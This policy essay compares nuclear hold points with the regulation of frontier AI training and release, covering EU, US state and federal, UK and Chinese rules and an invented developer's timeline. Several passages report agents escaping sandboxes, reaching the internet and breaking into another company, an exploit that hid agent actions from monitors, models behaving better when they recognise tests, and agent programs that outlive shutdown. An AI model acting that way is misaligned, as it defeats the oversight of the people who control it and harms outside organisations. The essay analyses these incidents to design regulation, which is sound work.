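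OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines the company's Californian and European duties in one document. Its risk processes apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might get round human oversight.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News reported in October. It will require large developers to produce safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act much closer to California's law. Illinois legislators have also taken up frontier AI in Senate Bill 315.

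### What authorities can do after the event

The European Commission has the strongest public power over general-purpose models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and can accept binding commitments instead of a restriction.

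The Commission's power is closer to ONR's power to halt work under way than to ONR's power to require consent. The developer may proceed until the Commission acts, and the Commission must first find the problem and justify its measure. For some harms that is too late, because an order to withdraw a model whose weights are already public would stop only the official downloads. The act also excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has no clear power to interrupt a dangerous training run.

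California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company ignores a stop point in its framework, it breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This works much like a derived power on a nuclear site, except that ONR can prevent a licensee from removing a derived power. Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A pledge such as the one Anthropic dropped in February would therefore bind a company only until it revised its framework.

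A court could also order a stop. In late September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. If a judge granted the order, it would be the first time a US state had placed such a stop point on a leading model. thezvi was unsure that the case had merit, and some commentators thought constitutional free speech protections would defeat it. A court also has to rely on the evidence the parties bring.

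### Where nobody has to ask first

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and creates no power of consent. According to the Associated Press, President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

The UK government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models before release by agreement with developers, but it cannot forbid a release. Existing regulators can act within their own fields. For example, ONR could use LC 22 to stop a licensee from connecting an AI model to a reactor's safety systems, but it has no authority over how a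 developer trains or sells the model.

China comes closest to requiring prior consent. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, it also needs official clearance before launch. The review mainly examines the content of the model's answers. It applies at release, so it does not cover models that are still in training or used only internally.

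The position in December 2026 is as follows.

| Arrangement | Who sets the stop | Evidence needed | Who releases it | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training runs | The company; any senior reviewer can veto, and monitors can stop a job | An approved safety case | The company | Internal accountability |
| OpenAI: release | The company, when tests show High or Critical capability | Test results and safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | The company's leadership, overseen by a board committee | Possible Californian penalty if it breaks its published framework |
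| Anthropic: delayed pre-training | The company | Progress on security and alignment that satisfies the company | The company | None |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, once a model is on the market | Grounds for a measure, such as an evaluation showing serious risk | The Commission | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody, beyond stops in the developer's own framework | Published framework, model reports and incident reports | No public release needed | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
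| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody | Framework and incident reports | No public release needed | Civil penalties |
| White House accord | The signatory companies | Internal controls and an external audit | The companies | No legal penalty |
| UK | Nobody | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | The companies | None |

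## Where would regulator-controlled stop points go in AI training and deployment?

Published proposals mostly put one stop point before the training run and another before release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes how developers could at first have to notify the government of a planned frontier run, later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually get a regulator's approval to start it. A regulator would also authorise the release of high-risk models.

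*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system that borrows from the US Federal Aviation Administration's aircraft certification. A developer would need a Training Authorization before a large training run. During the run, the regulator would list the requirements for deployment and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing that the developer make its safety case for release before development begins.

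The incidents of 2026 happened between those two gates, while developers were training and testing models. ONR's criteria for placing hold points lead to more stages than these proposals emphasise. The illustrative seven-stage design below takes some parts from named sources in the literature and the rest from applying ONR's practice to AI.

### Which steps can a developer undo?

ONR looks for stages where risk rises sharply, where early work rules out a later improvement, or where the licensee is doing something new. The second criterion applies differently to AI because a developer can abandon a training run and delete the weights, whereas a concrete slab is expensive to remove. Training a model is expensive but reversible until someone else has a copy.

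A developer cannot retrieve weights that it has published or that someone has stolen. It also cannot reverse an agent's actions on another company's computers, or take back dangerous instructions that a user has already read.

Theft and break-ins can happen before a model is released. *Certified Safe* points out that someone who steals the weights of an unreleased model is in the same position as a company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars training it. Since July OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. A regulator that controlled only release would have had no authority over the test that led to the July break-in.

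### Compute, capability and access as triggers

A developer needs to know in advance whether it must wait for the regulator's consent. The usual trigger is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, because the developer can calculate it before starting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what can be measured. Belfield would prefer to regulate by capability, but accepts compute as a substitute because developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it.

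A fixed compute threshold soon catches too many training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the compute used for frontier models doubles about every six months. If that trend continues, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would catch runs 1/64 the size of the largest in three years' time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that fixed thresholds will catch more models every year, at an accelerating rate, and could strain regulators.

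A capable model can also stay below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, or using more compute when the model answers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) criticises regulators for assuming that larger pre-training runs are the main source of new capability.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using compute as the main trigger for a pause, because tests can miss unknown risks, and using test results to adjust the compute threshold. Compute is a reasonable way to decide which developers must deal with a regulator, but a poor way to choose which stages need consent, because the size of a pre-training run does not show whether the model will have access to a command line.

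The illustrative design therefore also uses measured capability and type of access. Type of access means what the model can reach and who can use it, from a sealed sandbox to a file anyone can download.

### The start of a large run, and its checkpoints

During pre-training, the model only predicts text and has no tools, so little can go wrong outside the company. Some improvements are easy to make only at this stage, which is the reason to involve a regulator and was ONR's reason for controlling the technical galleries at Hinkley Point C.

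One example is filtering the training data to remove material that could help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose, with invented figures, that the filtering costs $2 million and brings a safety benefit worth $20 million. Before the run, the developer has no good argument against it. Afterwards, the developer would have to repeat a $300 million run to get the same benefit, and could argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate. Security for the weights also has to be ready before training produces a useful checkpoint, because the checkpoint could be stolen from then on.

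To release this stop point, the regulator would want a data plan, evidence of security and a schedule of tests. Belfield would also ask for the developer's forecast of the model's capabilities, which is the weakest part of the evidence because developers cannot reliably predict which skills a run will produce. At this stage a regulator can judge whether the data and security are in order, but not whether the finished model will be dangerous, so a light control is enough for most runs. A developer's first frontier run, or one far larger than its last, would be novel enough to justify a statutory consent.

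Tests at checkpoints during training then show whether the forecast was right. An early OpenAI framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Effective compute counts improvements in method as well as extra computation. If the method and the number of chips stay constant, the gaps between these tests grow during the run. In a 120-day run, tests at each doubling would fall on about days 15, 30, 60 and 120, leaving none between day 60 and the end. Testing every two weeks would avoid this gap.

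Engineers can copy a checkpoint and test it while training continues, so routine testing does not require pausing the run. The run would pause only if a result exceeded the agreed forecast by a set margin, and the regulator's lead inspector would then decide when it could continue. The main weakness is that testers may underrate a half-trained model because it performs tasks clumsily. OpenAI's early framework tried to correct for this by fine-tuning the model for dangerous skills before testing it.

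### Reinforcement learning with tools

The start of large-scale reinforcement learning with tools is the best point before release for a statutory consent. The model then begins to act, sometimes in ways its developers did not foresee. ONR's criteria all support a strong control here, because the risk rises sharply, the work is new, and a break-in by the model at another organisation could not be undone.

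Giving a model access to tools that can run code or reach a network would trigger the stop point if the model were above the compute threshold or an agreed capability level. The capability level would cover a strong model built from an existing one with too little compute to reach the threshold.

The release evidence would cover containment, monitoring and shutdown. Containment tests can reveal a lot. Before OpenAI restarted training in the autumn, it had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

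That result came from attacks by existing models, and further training may produce a model that attacks better than any of them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the outside evaluators had not verified the fixes. A regulator would need to repeat those attacks itself, or have someone independent do it, before it gave consent.

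Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded July incident through its new monitors. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into the other company. This is encouraging, but the evidence is partial because the engineers already knew what the attack looked like, and a replayed agent cannot change its behaviour in response to the monitors.

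A reactor vessel can stay in storage while the regulator decides, but people can only test a model by running it. The July break-in happened during a test. The consent would therefore have to cover large-scale testing with tools as well as training, while allowing small tests in strict isolation beforehand. It would also need to make some allowance for safety research. When OpenAI tightened its security requirements in August, it moved safety and alignment jobs to the new environments first.

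### Internal deployment

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that this stage appeared to lack governance. The laws described earlier now require some reporting on internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that existing frameworks do not specify what information developers should disclose.

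Internal deployment can sharply raise risk a second time because the model leaves the sandbox and works on real systems. It can also be hard to reverse. If the model writes part of the code that trains or monitors its successor, and engineers later discover a fault in the model, they may find it difficult to remove that code.

The trigger would be giving a model access to company code, research systems or the live internet. It should not depend on whether the model is already public, because staff may use a released model with fewer filters or more permissions than customers have. For that reason, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* counts staff use of both released and unreleased models as internal use. A statute would also have to define its terms. *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that "deploy" in existing rules could often cover internal use, but developers and regulators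 should not have to argue about the word's meaning after an incident.

OpenAI combines containment, monitoring and alignment. As staff give a model wider access, the company relies more on alignment, which is the hardest of the three to prove. A model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model exceeds its permissions in 5% of tasks when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 1%.

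The blocking threshold for test recognition in OpenAI's training guidelines could also apply to internal deployment. But developers usually detect recognition from the model's written reasoning, and a model may recognise that it is being tested without writing that down.

A better approach is to start with a small trial in which a few dozen staff use the model for ordinary work, with limited permissions and full monitoring. The developer would submit the results before widening access. The trial would cover few rare situations, but real work gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

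### Limited and general release

Limited release resembles trace-active commissioning at a nuclear plant. A few known users put the model to real use, and the developer can cut them off. If the model has already passed the stage of internal deployment with wide access, limited release needs a lighter control than that stage. The regulator would want to see misuse tests, the list of users and proof that the developer can withdraw access quickly. Selected customers have little reason to attack the safeguards, so a trial without incidents provides little evidence of how criminals would use the model.

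General release exposes the model to attackers. Suppose one request in a million gets past the safeguards. Testers who send 100,000 requests have about a 10% chance of seeing even one failure. If the public sends 50 million requests a day, about 50 will get through each day. The safety case should therefore show how the developer would notice failures and limit the damage, as well as how rarely the safeguards fail.

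The developer can still withdraw a hosted model, but this gets harder as customers build products on it. Belfield would let the regulator ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training if the evidence was inadequate. A consent could also allow release in steps, with a cap on the number of users or with the riskiest functions switched off. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that different risk levels may call for different strategies, such as gradual or gated release.

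### Publishing the weights

ONR can withdraw a consent, and the licensee must then stop, but withdrawing permission to publish a model's weights would not affect people who already had copies. Publishing weights therefore needs its own statutory consent, even for a model that already has consent for general release. The requirement would apply to any transfer of the weights out of the developer's control, including to a partner that could copy them.

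The developer would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards. Its testers would train the model to stop refusing, then train it further on dangerous material, using about as much money and skill as a serious attacker might have. They would compare the result with the best model already available to download. If the new model adds little risk, the case for publishing it is strong.

This evidence loses value over time, because people may find better ways to bring out a model's abilities a year after publication. The developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded. Requiring developers to host a model for several months before releasing its weights would allow time to find some of these faults, but would delay researchers who need the weights.

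### Four statutory consents and a layer of lighter stops

ONR uses its statutory power for selected stages and controls much of the rest through the licensee's own procedures. An AI law could do the same. Parliament would make it an offence for a developer to pass a stage specified by the regulator without the regulator's consent. The developer would write lighter stops into its own procedures, and the regulator could release those by email or in the minutes of a meeting.

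| Stage | Illustrative trigger | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large run | Planned training above 10²⁶ operations | The regulator's lead inspector, under the developer's procedures; statutory consent for a first or much larger run |
| Checkpoint | A test result well above the agreed forecast | The lead inspector, under the developer's procedures |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Tools that run code or reach a network | The regulator, by statutory consent |
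| Internal deployment | Access to company code, research systems or the internet | The regulator, by statutory consent |
| Limited release | First users outside the company | The lead inspector, under the developer's procedures |
| General release | Anyone can sign up | The regulator, by statutory consent |
| Release of weights | A copy leaves the developer's control | The regulator, by statutory consent |

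The triggers after the first row would apply only to models above the compute threshold or an agreed capability level. The regulator could also choose not to specify a stage. If a developer had deployed several similar models internally without trouble, a lighter stop might be enough for the next one, as it was for the second reactor vessel at Hinkley Point C.

The lighter layer works only if the developer cannot remove it on its own. In California, a developer can delete a stop point from its published framework on its own. To prevent this, the regulator would need a power like the one in LC 19(2) to approve the relevant procedures.

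ONR also expects a large site to keep a schedule of its upcoming hold points, listing the accountable person, supporting documents and target dates for each. A developer with several models in training could keep a similar schedule. For a lighter hold point, ONR should agree the release criteria as well as the method of release. If AI hold points worked the same way, a developer would know before a run what result would stop it.

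### One safety case, revised at each stop

Some safety researchers would write a separate safety case for each stage, including one for pre-training. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that this separates decisions that depend on one another, and argue that a safety case should follow a system from the start of development to its retirement. They think too much work on frontier AI relies on testers finding nothing wrong with a finished model to argue that it is safe. For an aircraft engine, the safety argument also depends on engineers having made sound decisions throughout its design, and testing is only part of it.

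The criticism does not rule out several stop points. Nuclear licensees pass many hold points and update the safety case as they go. An AI developer could likewise keep a single safety case and update it, and the regulator would examine the parts each new stage depends on. For example, the argument for internal deployment would still have to cover the choice of training data and any misbehaviour during reinforcement learning.

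Feakins and colleagues also warn against turning safety cases into fixed standards, because the method comes from goal-setting regulation. *Certified Safe* instead lists requirements, which is closer to the agreed criteria at Vogtle 3. The two approaches suit different kinds of evidence. A regulator can limit how long a shutdown may take to work and measure the result, but it cannot write an equally clear test for whether a model will respect its permissions in a situation nobody has imagined. The developer would have to argue that it will.

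### Changes to a released model

A new version can behave worse than the old one, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra, so a regulator could not safely let a developer reuse the earlier model's results just because the version number had changed by only a tenth.

LC 22 offers a model for regulating these updates. The developer would classify each update by the harm it could cause if it went wrong. It could fix a display fault without the regulator's approval. Further training or a new tool within tested limits would need a release from the lead inspector, a lighter step than a consent. A new type of access, or a change that might take the model past a capability threshold, would need a new consent. Developers should be able to release an urgent security fix at once and report it afterwards, because waiting would leave users exposed.

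The rules would also have to cover changes that involve no training. *Beyond Training* found that existing regimes impose duties based on training compute but none based on inference, the computing a model uses when it answers. A developer may make a released model considerably more capable by letting it reason for ten times as long, without changing its weights.

Small updates can also add up. Suppose a 10% rise in a capability score requires a new consent. Four successive updates of 6% would each fall below that threshold but together raise the score by 26%. The regulator should measure each change against the last version it reviewed.

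The regulator would also need to know that the public is using the version of the model it reviewed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could produce verifiable receipts for the work they run. These receipts could show that a deployed model is one that passed the required tests.

### Checking that a run has really stopped

A stop order covers the known jobs, but the regulator also has to check that the developer has not moved the work elsewhere.

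For a known job, stopping the model may not be enough, because an agent may have started a program that keeps running after the agent stops (*Safe AI Evaluation*, 2026). OpenAI's Control Room would not necessarily catch this, because it cuts off further model output, which the program may not need. The paper proposes an independent verifier that looks for running processes and pending tasks and confirms that the agent has lost its access permissions. The agents must not be able to change the verifier's criteria or records. The check should follow an immediate shutdown without delaying it, and it confirms only the conditions the verifier examined.

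A regulator should also test how long the whole process takes. Business Today reported that, in September, OpenAI's monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Most of the delay therefore came after the review began. Before allowing reinforcement learning with tools, a regulator could raise an unannounced false alert and time the response until the verifier confirms the shutdown.

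Hidden work is harder to rule out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a registry of the jobs in a data centre and showing that enough of the available chip-hours went to other work. A centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If 97% of these are accounted for, about 2.2 million are not. That is only 1% of a pre-training run that uses all the chips for 90 days, but two months of such gaps could hide a reinforcement learning run that needs 4 million. The method is therefore better at confirming that a developer has stopped pre-training than that it has stopped the riskier work that follows.

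A developer could also falsify the records. To detect this, an inspector might rerun a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds a check for training runs. Performance normally improves predictably as training compute increases, so invented checkpoints that broke this pattern would look suspicious. Accounting for all the compute would also leave the developer less of it for producing convincing fakes.

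Other proposals rely on the chips themselves. In Belfield's scheme, an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips, and a late reply may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared run. Engineers could also make the connections between small groups of chips too slow for the groups to train a large model together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes digital licences that let a chip do a fixed amount of work, after which it shuts down or slows until the operator gets a new licence. A regulator could use these licences to make training stop by default, but harmless jobs on the same chips would be interrupted too.

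*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the regimes it examined had an independent technical way to confirm reported compute or check that companies had disclosed every relevant run. Without one, a regulator would have to rely mainly on the developer's job records, inspectors inside the company and staff who report violations.

### An imagined developer

Larkfield is an invented London company that wants to release its first frontier model in December 2028, under an invented law that follows the design above. The table below lists its five planned stop points. Model development moves faster than construction, so Larkfield sends its documents in two parts. It sends its plan, with the proposed tests and pass marks, about three months before each stage, and the results shortly before the decision.

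| Stop point | Main documents | Plan sent; results sent | Who decides | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Data plan, weight security, capability forecast | 1 December 2027; 14 February 2028 | Larkfield's safety board, 16 February; the regulator's director, by consent, 23 February | 1 March |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Containment attacks, monitoring tests, shutdown drill | 17 April; 7 July | Safety board, 10 July; director, by consent, 14 July | 17 July |
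| Internal deployment | Behaviour tests, small trial, access limits | 10 July; 29 September | Safety board, 3 October; director, by consent, 6 October | 9 October |
| Limited release to 40 organisations | Misuse tests, user list, withdrawal drill | 7 August; 30 October | Safety board, 1 November; lead inspector, at a minuted meeting, 3 November | 6 November |
| General release | Full safety case, including findings from limited release | 11 September; 4 December | Safety board, 6 December; director, by consent, 8 December | 11 December |

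Larkfield needs a consent to start pre-training because this is its first frontier run. In each case the safety board decides first, after reading a dissent report from an employee outside the project. The regulator publishes its reasons for each consent.

On 30 April a checkpoint does much better on computer security tests than Larkfield forecast, so the company's procedures require it to pause the run. Four days later the lead inspector releases the run by email, because the model still has no tools and its weights are secure. Larkfield uses the weeks before the July decision to add another network barrier to its containment plan.

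In the results for internal deployment, the model shows signs of recognising 30% of the behaviour tests, above the agreed limit of 20%. Larkfield's board approves the deployment anyway and promises better tests. The director consents only to use by 200 engineers, who may not use the model on the code that trains and monitors models. This matches ONR's approach to open items, because the unfinished work cannot affect anything that the restricted stage makes permanent. Larkfield's new tests bring the figure down to 12% in late November, and the director widens the consent before the December release.

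Larkfield has no plans to publish the weights. If that changed, it would need a sixth decision, and the consent for general release would not cover publication.

### What waiting would cost Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield has 50,000 chips, each costing $2 an hour whether or not it is in use, so an idle day costs $2.4 million. Pre-training ends on 30 June, and the same chips are then idle until the regulator consents to the start of reinforcement learning with tools.

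If Larkfield sends its first documents on 3 July and the review takes three months, training resumes on 2 October. The chips are idle for 93 days, which costs about $223 million. On the timetable above, the regulator reviews the containment plan during pre-training and needs only the final results in July, so the chips are idle for 16 days, which costs about $38 million. The regulator asks for the same evidence in both cases, so most of the difference comes from when the review starts.

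Preparing early also carries a risk, because part of the plan can become obsolete if a checkpoint differs from what was expected. If there is a one in five chance that this adds 30 days, the expected cost rises by $14 million to about $53 million, which is still less than a quarter of the cost of starting late.

If 70% of the idle chips could do other work of equal value, the two waits would cost about $67 million and $12 million. With ten times as many chips, every cost would be ten times larger, so a regulator would have to make the final decision quickly as clusters grow. Belfield expects risk assessments before training to add little burden because companies already do much of the planning. That may be true of the paperwork, but the cost of waiting depends on whether the regulator can review the assessment while the chips are busy.

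The safeguards also use compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies widely between jobs. If 60% of Larkfield's chips produce model output during its 68-day reinforcement learning run, monitoring would cost about $20 million. If Larkfield took the risk seriously, it would pay this even without a regulator.

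## Should a regulator have this power over AI?

Proposals to make AI developers ask permission predate the incidents of 2026. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave three reasons to regulate frontier models specifically: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and copies can spread quickly. They considered licences justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other forms of regulation looked inadequate, and warned that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. Much of today's disagreement is about whether licensing is justified for the models of 2026.

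### The case for asking first

Requiring prior consent puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to wait if it cannot show that its sandbox will hold. If the government only has the power to intervene, it has to show that the sandbox is likely to fail, and training continues in the meantime. Evidence about a new model is usually unclear, so the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. It is also more practical to put the burden on the developer, which already has the weights, the logs and the staff who understand them.

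The argument for this power is strongest for steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. A court can fine the developer afterwards, but other people will already have copies.

Competition is another reason to give a regulator this power. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because it feared losing ground to rivals. A law that applied to every developer in the market would remove most of that fear, since rivals would face the same wait, but fear of developers in other countries would remain.

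Whether consent is worth its cost depends on how often it would prevent serious harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that one bad decision in training or release would cause $50 billion of harm, that a review would catch half of such decisions, and that each review costs $40 million in idle chips and staff time, close to what Larkfield paid for its 16-day wait. The review then pays for itself if more than one decision in 625 would otherwise go that badly. If a power to halt work would already catch a fifth of the bad decisions in time, consent would catch only a further 30%, and the threshold rises to one in 375. If there is no halt power and reviewers catch only a tenth, it is one in 125. Supporters of consent believe the real odds are worse than this, while critics doubt both the odds and the reviewers' ability to catch bad decisions, and nobody has good data on either.

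### The case against

A regulator can fairly refuse consent only if it can say what would have satisfied it, and for AI it often could not. OpenAI regards a rigorous safety case for frontier training as a goal, and its researchers know its models better than any inspector would.

*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, examines whether approval regulation would suit frontier AI. Under approval regulation, a company must run required experiments, and the government grants a licence based partly or wholly on the results. A drug regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a particular substance for a stated condition, and researchers can count in trials how many patients recover. Carpenter and Ezell found the fit with frontier AI weak in several respects. The product is hard to define, and nobody can list its possible harms with confidence. The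 harm may also spread beyond the people who use it, and several companies may share the work of making and deploying it. They did not rule approval out, and thought that better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these difficulties.

Without a settled standard, a regulator may approve any submission that looks thorough, or it may keep asking for more. The nuclear industry has standards, and Fingleton still complains about safety cases of tens of thousands of pages.

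A regulator would need about 130 specialists, plus lawyers and managers, if six developers each brought four models a year to four statutory consents and ten specialists spent six weeks on each consent. That would be 96 consents and 5,760 weeks of specialist work a year. A government could afford 130 people, especially if it charged developers as ONR charges licensees. It would be harder to find people who can spot flaws that a developer's own staff have missed. Such people exist, as METR and Redwood Research showed at OpenAI this autumn, but the companies want to hire them too.

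The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that governments could not keep powerful models scarce for long, because training gets cheaper and enforcement would need intrusive monitoring. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies, and that if most software depended on a few models, one flaw could affect all of it at once. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they preferred to make society more resilient, for instance by strengthening the defences of the systems that attackers target.

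Part of this argument still holds. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁴ in four years, well below any threshold now in use. Requiring consent would therefore delay dangerous abilities but not prevent their spread. But a delay of a few years at the frontier is useful if defenders use the time, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own approach needs time to work.

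Paperwork also takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a full set of consents costs $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of it, while a newcomer with revenue of $50 million spends 40%. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as several bills do, but this also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

A government that can refuse consent can also demand something in return for granting it. China's clearance process mainly examines the content of a model's output, and a Western government could be tempted to do the same. Governments already press technology companies without any such power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November President Trump lobbied the board of the chipmaker Nvidia to take back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive, and that the directors did so.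 A president would have more leverage over a company whose next model needed his administration's consent.

**Moving abroad.** Trump has claimed that Google wants to build a plant in Finland because permits are too hard to get in the United States. His claim concerns construction permits, and a company that moves its servers abroad must still follow the rules of the countries where it sells. When Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, made changes and restored the service about four weeks later. In 2024, Meta instead responded to European rules by withholding from the EU a new model that could process images. Neither case involved training, which a company can move abroad more easily than it can move its customers.

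### Companies that ask for regulation

Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump replied by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. One possible answer is that they expect the rules to hurt their rivals more.

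Altman's record gives some support to this suspicion. In May 2023 he asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. OpenAI had a clear lead in 2023 and much closer competitors in 2025, so his position moved with his company's commercial interest. This does not prove that he acted from self-interest, because the administration and the technology had also changed.

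A proposed rule is better judged by whether it would constrain the company proposing it than by that company's motives. The blocking power that Amodei proposed would apply to Anthropic's own models. A rule that let the leading laboratories agree on limits among themselves would be more suspect. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, rejected all measures that he says would exempt AI companies from competition law and let them help write their own regulations. His concern also applies to the joint standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create. If a regulator adopted its standards, these companies would have set the requirements for their competitors.

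Opponents of strict rules have interests too. In a post, Trump called AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Both men answer to voters and donors who want the investment. Their prediction that strict rules would ruin the industry also needs evidence. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer and still released GPT-6 Astra in September. The company chose the timing itself, so the comparison with an outside regulator is imperfect, but the pause did not ruin OpenAI.

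Employees who support strict rules are harder to accuse of commercial motives. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, endorsed a bill that would ban superintelligence and stop much of their employers' work. But they may have joined these companies because they already worried about the technology, so their views are not a random sample of expert opinion either.

### The bills in Congress

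The UK government has no frontier AI bill. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares laws in California, New York and Illinois, which rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Most current proposals for a federal power to stop a model are in the US Congress.

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill is milder than their 2023 proposal for a licensing regime run by an independent body. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and ban the deployment of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless its developer took part and handed over what the department asked for, which could include the weights. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day.

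The bill would not let the department reject a model because of its test results. A developer could cooperate fully, receive a report describing a serious danger, and release the model the next day. The ban covers only access outside the developer's custody, so it would not apply to internal deployment, although developers would have to take part in the programme from the start of a training run. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and the bill provides no money for it. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation, which will concern anyone worried about state power.

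The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies on audits and a power to halt. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's training, deployment or internal use of a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The government would also license independent organisations to assess developers, which would partly address the staffing problem. The drafters evidently saw a danger that these organisations would lose their independence from the industry, and the bill would have Congress's auditors report on this each year.

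The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would apply only to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. An operator that offers such a system to others would be covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day.

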